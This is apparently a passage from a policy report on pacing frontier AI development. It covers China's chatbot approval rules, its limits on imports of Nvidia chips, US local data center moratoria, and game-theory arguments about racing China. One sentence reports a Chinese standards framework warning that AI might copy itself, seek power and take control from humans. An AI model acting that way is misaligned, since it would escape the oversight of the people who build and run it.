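Scholars disagree about whether this is a licensing system. Angela Zhang has described it as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks officials turned it into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied. The testing that Bit Wise describes supports Sheehan's view, because a company that never satisfies the officials can't launch, even though no company formally fails.

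The officials mainly test what a model will say. The interim measures require its output to reflect "core socialist values," and a technical document from February 2024 set numerical standards for this. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. The model must also answer nearly all the harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

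### What the rules leave alone

The interim measures apply to services for the public in China. They exempt research and development, as well as companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house without the regulator's approval.

Delaying a product's release can have little effect on development, as Baidu's experience in 2023 shows. The company unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March but could not open it to everyone until August 31. In the meantime it announced an improved version of the underlying model, and another followed in October.

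Approvals have become routine since then. The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024, or about 16 a month in the first year. It accepted another 48 services in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Nobody outside the government knows how many other companies are still waiting for approval, because the regulator publishes only its approvals.

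The penalties also became milder before the measures took effect. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the final text dropped the draft's fines and gave companies a chance to correct problems. Officials can still suspend a service if a company refuses to do so or commits a serious violation.

Some rules do cover training data. The 2024 technical document tells developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. A later national standard adds advice on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the data. The introduction to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts amid "cutthroat competition."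 Even full enforcement would only make the data more expensive to prepare, since the standard doesn't limit the size of a training run.

China's rules on AI ethics come closest to regulating research itself. Institutions review their own projects, and outside experts also examine high-risk ones, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. These reviews could stop a dangerous experiment, but a company's own committee is unlikely to block a model the company's future depends on.

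More recent rules mostly concern how people use AI. One, for example, bans companies from offering minors a virtual companion, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks and more safety oversight. Its wording is broad enough to support later controls on training.

### The Party's informal hold

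Chinese officials can influence companies in several ways. The law requires companies to let Communist Party members form a Party organization inside them. State investors also hold small "golden shares" in some internet businesses, which can give them a say in how those businesses are run. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. Regulators can also summon executives for a talk, and most executives heed what they are told.

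The campaign against internet companies from 2020 to 2022 showed how much force the government could apply when it wanted to:

| Target | What officials did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate | Stopped its share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin | Ant never raised the planned $34 billion |
| Alibaba | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for abusing its market power | Alibaba had to stop making sellers avoid rival sites |
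| Didi, a ride-hailing company | Blocked new users in July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York | Didi could not register new users for 18 months |
| Tutoring companies | Banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in July 2021 | New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people that year |
| Video game companies | Approved no new games from July 2021 to April 2022 | Many small studios closed |

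Officials used existing powers for much of this, including a 2008 competition law. They wanted to reduce financial risk, protect data and weaken companies that had become too powerful. AI was not the main target, but officials could slow its development in much the same way. A frontier developer may be even easier to stop than an app company, because it needs large data centers and a lot of electricity, most of which comes from state-owned grid companies.

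The campaign also hurt the economy. Alibaba's share price fell by about four-fifths in two years, though pandemic lockdowns and rising interest rates contributed. By the summer of 2022, nearly a fifth of young people looking for work in China's cities could not find any. By then, the Party's leaders had promised to support internet companies again. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a meeting to encourage private business, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended. So the government can slow an industry quickly, but after that experience it would probably want a strong reason to do it again.

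### Keeping American chips out

The Chinese government has restricted its own developers' computing power, even when the United States allowed the sale of chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export controls, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. An industry insider quoted in Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips* said officials now believed Chinese chipmakers could meet the demand.

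The much stronger H200 was a harder test of that belief. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, but by early January Chinese officials had reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*).

In July the government prepared to let selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said this would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The planned total was under 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to favor Chinese chips for running finished models.

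The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure may be too high. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the previous quarter were $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips outside that quarter, or there are fewer than the sources think.

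If the figure is right, the stockpile is an enormous amount of unused computing power. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, a realistic rate for training, 600,000 of them would take about five days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The chips presumably belong to several companies, but even 100,000 of them would make a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

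Chinese companies wanted more chips than they had. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by late October, about three times its price a year earlier. Several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000 H200s, and AsiaOne reports that other small batches arrived through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product.

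Beijing's limits have therefore probably slowed Chinese frontier development, but it is unclear by how much. Companies could rent chips abroad, at least until the United States tightened its rules on this in November. US export controls also caused much of the original shortage. But if the chips are in Hong Kong, the Chinese government could ease the shortage by letting them in.

China's reason is fear of depending on the United States. A company that can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants has little reason to help Huawei improve its own. The fear is reasonable, because the American government has repeatedly changed what China may buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace."

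### Keeping people and companies in

The Chinese government also tries to stop AI expertise from leaving. Since early 2026, some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that officials were extending this requirement to well-known startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of some executives now need permission even for a short trip. Similar limits used to apply mostly to managers of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields.

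New national travel rules that took effect on September 15 let officials stop citizens from leaving China for breaking technology import or export rules and endangering the country's "industrial or technological security." Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the travel rules give the government a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn its limits only from cases.

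The government's worries grew after Meta bought Manus, which makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Beijing still made Meta undo the deal and has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

These restrictions could slow or speed up Chinese AI development. Researchers who can't easily travel will learn less from colleagues abroad, and startups with fewer foreign investors may have less to spend. But Chinese developers may keep people who would otherwise have joined American ones. Bloomberg points out that ambitious researchers may now decide to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them too valuable to let go.

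### AI Plus and the support for growth

Even with these restrictions, the government wants much more AI in the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus initiative, with plans to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70 percent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

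Public money supports the companies that build AI and AI chips. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and a chip fund set up the year before has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Many cities give smaller companies vouchers to spend on computing, and some provinces reduce electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips. The AI fund is tiny compared with the more than $400 billion that five American technology companies invested in 2025.

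China's greatest advantage is electricity. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added roughly 50. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which don't produce power all the time, but Chinese developers are still unlikely to run short of electricity before chips. The limits on purchases of H200 chips therefore restrict the input they find hardest to replace.

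### Is China racing to build superhuman AI?

Some Americans believe that China's leaders are trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI first.

Some evidence supports this view. In April 2023, the Party's top leaders called for attention to "general artificial intelligence," although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming for superintelligence. But these are two companies' ambitions, and American executives say similar things without speaking for their government.

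The other reading is that Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. AI Plus fits this reading better, since its headline targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is. A country with that aim can accept being several months behind, because slightly older models are still good enough for work such as running a warehouse.

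China's treatment of the H200 chip is better evidence of its priorities than either side's slogans, because the government had to choose between advancing frontier AI and protecting its chip industry. Officials reserved the scarce imports for training, which suggests that they care about frontier AI. But they also left most of the chips outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. If they expected superhuman AI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, they would be unlikely to do that. China's leaders more likely expect a long contest in which an independent chip industry matters more than a few months' progress. They could change their minds quickly if they came to share the American view of what is at stake.

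### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials speak about AI risk more readily than President Trump does. In 2023 Xi proposed an international initiative that calls for AI to remain under human control. A Chinese standards committee went further in September 2024, warning in a framework that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework is only guidance, however, and doesn't require any developer to stop training.

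When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing reacted mostly to what he had written about China. In his essay, he said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he asked the United States to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

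Neither reply said whether China would slow down if the United States did. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Those risks could include the loss of control that worries Amodei, but a security minister may be thinking at least as much about foreign spying and threats to the Party.

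Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question about such proposals is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the best chips. The objection has some force, because a slowdown that preserved the American lead would require China to accept second place. But China's limits on H200 imports weaken it a little, because they show that its government has been willing to give up computing power when it saw a national interest in doing so. Beijing could also order its developers to slow down far more easily than Washington could.

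## Data center permits and moratoria

American towns and counties have used ordinary planning powers to stop tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers, which frontier developers need for training. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that more than 300 local moratoria, or temporary bans on new projects, were in force across 45 states in early November. These bans affect domestic development, unlike the review of finished models. But residents mostly object to higher electricity bills and heavy water use, and a builder who loses one site can often find another.

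### Who can say no

A large data center needs several approvals. They come roughly in this order, although a builder can pursue some of them at the same time:

| Approval | Who decides | How it can stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town, city or county board | Refusing to rezone the land or grant a special permit |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, under state and federal rules | Finding no spare capacity, or quoting a wait of several years |
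| Electricity tariff | State utility commission | Setting charges that make the site too expensive |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state environmental agency | Refusing permits for generators, water use or wastewater |
| Building permit | Local building department | Rejecting plans that break the building code |
| Tax exemption | State legislature or local council | Withdrawing money the builder was counting on |

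Zoning gives local officials the most freedom to refuse a data center, because an elected board can decide that a project doesn't suit the area. A building department has to approve plans that meet the code. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers, so they are more likely to delay a data center than to reject it.

A permit requirement only slows a company if someone enforces it. In 2024 xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data center without an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after xAI had trained and released a new model, Grok 3.

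### The spread of local bans

The number of moratoria rose quickly in 2026. Hunter's figures come from a University of Virginia research group, which reviewed 73 moratoria that local governments passed in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. It found only 28 for September. Moratoria usually last a year, but local governments have extended at least 25. *The Rack Report* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes them as "time-outs" for rewriting land-use rules.

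Many of these places, including Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, had no data center proposal to stop. The number of moratoria is therefore a poor measure of how much construction they prevented.

Voters have been more hostile to data centers than officials have. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them by 86 percent to 14, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). On November 3, voters across the country approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centers. All 13 measures that favored data centers failed, with an average of 20 percent of the vote.

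State governments have been more cautious. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) says she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay.

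States have also become less willing to offer data centers incentives. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11 percent of recent data center bills offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in his survey a year earlier. In June, Arizona began a three-year pause on granting new sales tax breaks to data centers.

### New York's one-year pause

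New York was the first state to impose a data center moratorium. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the Senate (44 to 16) and the Assembly (102 to 39) passed a bill on June 4, 2026, to stop certain permits for a year. The bill covered projects above 20 megawatts, created separate electricity and water rates for them, and required a public hearing before any permit.

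Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill, but on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order, which SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) describes. For up to a year, the state's environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits to data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already accepted the application as complete. Meanwhile, another department is studying the effects on energy, water and air to set common standards. The pause ends once those standards are final, but builders will still need local approval.

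Fifty megawatts can run at least 25,000 chips, since each chip uses up to two kilowatts. The order therefore covers any new commercial site large enough to train a frontier model on 100,000 chips. It exempts data centers for manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

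It is hard to say how much construction the order stopped. New York had four very large data centers operating and 39 pending applications for more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The property news site Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion. But a single project in Genesee County would cost $19.4 billion, and one of Hochul's aides expected the order to affect projects that still needed discretionary permits. Bisnow's figure either excludes that project or is far too low.

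New York is also a small market, and builders who couldn't wait a year had larger ones to choose from. Data centers in New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about 6 percent of Virginia's 11,275 megawatts.

The legislature's stricter bill was finally on its way to Hochul in early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

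### How much construction opponents have stopped

National estimates vary widely, partly because some count delays as well as cancellations. Data Center Watch counts both, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports its second-quarter figures. The climate company Relae counts only cancellations, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarizes its findings. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on public records and financial information.

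| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January to early October | Canceled | Not given | Over $260 billion |

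These figures overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice, but they show that opposition has grown since 2025. Data Center Watch found about as much disruption in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 through formal denials or zoning bans, and the builders withdrew the other five.

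Some of these data centers might never have opened anyway. Builders often propose more sites than they need, and projects also fail because they can't get electricity or money. Data Center Watch itself warned in an earlier report that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape."

### Bills, water and AI itself

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Opponents most often cited the use of water, energy and other resources, followed by quality of life, higher utility bills and pollution, especially noise. The University of Virginia group found similar reasons behind the moratoria.

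Concern about AI also plays some part. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) links the November votes to "a groundswell of anger over the AI boom," and Bernard describes local complaints merging with a wider backlash. Some of that concern may be missing from the official reasons, because a zoning board that refuses a project usually has to cite its effects on the surrounding area. A board worried about AI therefore has good legal reason to cite local effects, such as those on water, instead.

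Few communities seem to have acted because they thought frontier models were dangerous. Companies can meet most of the objections communities did raise by paying for new power plants, using less water or building farther from homes. New York's order tells officials to publish a template for negotiating benefits such as child care funding and direct payments to communities. A town that wants lower bills may accept such benefits, but they would not satisfy someone who wants to slow AI.

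National politicians have tied moratoria to AI more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Some leading House Democrats also urged a national moratorium after the November 2026 elections.

### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland has also used its control of the grid to limit new data centers. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider, before connecting a data center, whether the local network was short of capacity and whether the data center could supply its own power. The national grid operator then indicated that it would not connect new data centers around Dublin until about 2028. Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and more than 20 percent by 2023.

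The Irish regulator adopted its earlier policy a year before ChatGPT came out, because it was worried about blackouts. In December 2025 it replaced that policy with one that lets new data centers connect to the grid if they provide generation or storage to match their demand and eventually cover 80 percent of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. These conditions raise the cost of building data centers but don't limit computing.

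Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and electricity. Many builders went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data center markets in Asia. A national limit covers a larger area than a county's, but companies can still get around either one by building outside it.

### The federal push to build faster

The Trump administration wants more data centers. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directs federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It also directs them to offer federal land, where local zoning has much less force. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to take a bigger role in connecting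 large electricity users to the grid.

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which simplifies federal permits for infrastructure. It should help power plants, but Hunter points out that data centers typically don't need federal permits. The act therefore does little for a data center whose application a county board has rejected.

Trump has pressured local governments mainly by criticizing them. In August he wrote that communities opposing data centers would "end up being backwards and poor." His December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a federal law to override many of them, but it largely exempted state rules on data center infrastructure.

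Some states have gone further than the federal government in overriding local refusals. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying their zoning rules to certain large data centers. The law also gives most of the tax revenue to the state instead of the localities, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. Some legislators want to restore local control, but the governor doesn't want to reopen the issue.

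In July 2026, supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, asked staff to study a pause. The county's lawyer told them that existing state law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). In September the board voted for a pause anyway, and a builder might be able to challenge it in court.

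### Do refusals slow frontier AI or move it?

Planned construction still far exceeds cancellations. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The 16 projects in Relae's count are equal to about half a percent of that total by number and 2 percent by value. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko 2026) reports that investment kept rising despite the opposition.

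But the canceled projects were unusually big, averaging $4 billion each, about four times the average for planned projects, and frontier training needs big sites. If cancellations continued for five years at the rate in Heatmap's higher estimate, they would total about $1.7 trillion, more than half the value of everything now planned, though builders would propose new sites in the meantime.

A company that loses a site can try many others. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 300 moratoria cover less than 1 percent of them. A model can also be trained far from its users. After residents and environmental groups fought xAI's turbines in Memphis, the company put turbines for its next data center a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials let it run them temporarily without a permit.

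Moving to a new site still takes time, because the site may have to wait years for a grid connection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. For a company in that position, losing a site that already has electricity means less computing power for a while. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that up to half the capacity due that year could be late, but shortages of power and equipment can cause such delays without any local opposition.

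Local refusals have probably made computing more expensive and delayed some of it, but they are not known to have delayed a frontier training run. The largest developers have several sites and can prioritize their most important training runs, so a shortage would probably hit smaller companies and less urgent work first. Frontier runs could still be delayed if many more places with spare electricity refuse data centers, or if Congress passes a national moratorium, which would limit companies to their existing sites and any they could build abroad.

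## Whether slowing at home would hand the lead to China

American officials most often justify racing ahead by pointing to China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. He is right that the United States would eventually lose its lead if it slowed down alone. But that lead is probably several months, and Chinese developers learn from American models, so the United States could probably develop AI at half speed for about a year before China caught up.

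### The case for racing

The argument runs like this:

1. The country with the best AI will have decisive military and economic power.
2. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States slows down, it will therefore lose its lead to China, along with the power that comes with it.

LawAI connects this reasoning to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. Before then, China had seemed well behind. Advocates of racing took R1 as proof that China could build models at least as good as the best American ones, and concluded that the United States had to go faster.

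Some politicians now think that even a tiny lead is worth defending. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, a news story that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted in June 2026, quotes Representative Brian Mast as saying that Americans could use a six-day lead to find and plug holes in their software, while China could use the same lead to exploit those holes. But if six days are enough, the United States could give up most of a lead of several months and still have time for its repairs.

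The link between AI and national power is also less certain than the argument assumes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. He adds that if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

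Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China expects to stay one or two years behind America in AI models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons. If so, having better models might not be enough for America to win.

Even if both premises are true, the United States would lose its lead only if the slowdown lasted long enough for China to catch up. How long that would take depends on the size of the lead and how China's progress would change.

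### When racing is the best reply

Game theory helps to separate two versions of the argument. In the table below, each country either races or slows down. The scores are made up and run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American score first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. The scores are the same for China, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing together.

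Now suppose both governments believe that very fast development is dangerous no matter who does it, perhaps because people could lose control of the result. Winning alone then looks worse than slowing together:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. With these numbers, the United States should slow down if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

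If Bessent is right that China will race regardless, the United States should race too, whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The distinction matters only if China might slow down. Which game they are in then depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. A president who calls the danger a hoax will see a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, talks and inspections could lead both sides to slow down by giving each more confidence that the other will do the same.

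Two governments can hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game goes on for years, because each can speed up again when it catches the other cheating. Neither gains much from breaking a deal if the other would find out quickly.

A government might also value winning alone less because of how its rival would react. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* argues that pushing to win would be a blunder even if American AI stayed under control and in the right hands. It asks American readers to imagine that China is at least six months ahead, with so much secrecy that nobody can tell exactly how far. A government that was behind might take desperate risks to avoid defeat, and China's leaders could feel the same about an American lead.

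### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI's average of seven months is the best-known estimate of the US lead, but there are several others. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, discusses whether the gap will grow. By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describe a very small gap.

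| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Possibly up to 9 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models of any country since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
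| China Daily | Performance of the top Chinese and American models | About 3 percent |
| Stanford HAI | Top Chinese and American models | "Closed almost completely" |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. A small gap in scores can take months to close. If the best models' scores rose by 5 percent a year, a 3 percent gap would equal about seven months of progress. Chinese models may also do better on well-known public tests than on private ones. In private testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed worse than the company's own report suggested.

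Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the four-month figure is a sign that the lead may have shrunk this year. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Seven or eight months is a reasonable working figure, but the true lead could be half that.

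### Why an American slowdown would also slow China

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slowing American AI development would also slow China's. The group reasons that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

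How much an American slowdown would slow China depends on where China's progress comes from. In the forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources into two groups. Homegrown progress comes from China's own computing power, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, researchers returning home, and the use of American models as research tools. An American slowdown wouldn't affect all of these equally, since a smuggled chip, for instance, would work just as well if American models stopped improving.

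Suppose the United States and China now improve their models at the same speed, and the United States slows to a fraction *s* of that speed. If a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on American progress, that share slows by the same factor, and China's speed becomes (1 − *d*) + *ds*. The United States then loses (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) months of its lead each month, which is the difference between the two speeds.

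Suppose the United States leads by eight months and halves its speed. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress at all, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts 16 months. If half of Chinese progress does, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and lasts 32 months.

The time gained for safety work is shorter than that. American developers working at half speed take 16 months to do eight months' work, so researchers gain eight extra months. If the lead is *L* months, researchers gain *L*/(1 − *d*) months in total by the time it runs out. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but doesn't change that total.

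| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US | How long an 8-month lead lasts at half speed | At three-quarters speed | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 21 months | 43 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 32 months | 64 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 64 months | 128 months | 32 months |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI. By this formula, a country with an eight-month lead could gain an extra year if a third of Chinese progress depended on the United States, and two years if two-thirds did. In both cases, the United States would use up its whole lead. If it wanted to keep four months of the lead, it would gain half as much time.

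Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress depends on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts said this wasn't the only explanation for the companies' progress. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that slowing American AI development alone might be enough to slow AI worldwide, without a treaty. It admits that this is speculation, since Chinese researchers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, and calls for measuring the dependence.

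The formula also oversimplifies China's response. It assumes that China isn't already improving faster than the United States. If it is, the lead will shrink even without a slowdown. China could also speed up by spending more or by letting in the Nvidia chips it has kept out.

Treating the share as fixed is a bigger simplification. A Chinese developer that is eight months behind could keep learning from existing American models even if American developers stopped work tomorrow. The slowdown would hold it back mostly as it caught up and had less left to copy. China might therefore close much of the gap faster than the table suggests, but then struggle to overtake the United States.

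Automated AI research could overturn this calculation. If better models greatly speed up the work of building their successors, a country that slows down loses progress now and also advances more slowly later. A rival that overtook it could then pull away quickly. This is the best reason to worry about unilateral restraint, though the prospect of such a speedup is also one of the main reasons people want restraint.

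The United States can also lengthen its lead by holding China back in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei makes this point himself and thinks the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from both measures, so its estimate calls for some caution.

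These strategies involve a tradeoff, because stopping distillation lengthens the lead but also makes China less dependent on American progress. A 16-month lead over an independent China gives the same 16 months of extra time as an eight-month lead over a China that depends on the United States for half its progress. But the longer lead is safer, because it relies less on how much China depends on American progress, which nobody knows.

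### Four ways to pace American developers

Lifland and colleagues offer four tentative ways for the US government to pace its own companies:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to stop improving their best models, including those they use only in-house. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so that they couldn't secretly use it to build stronger models.
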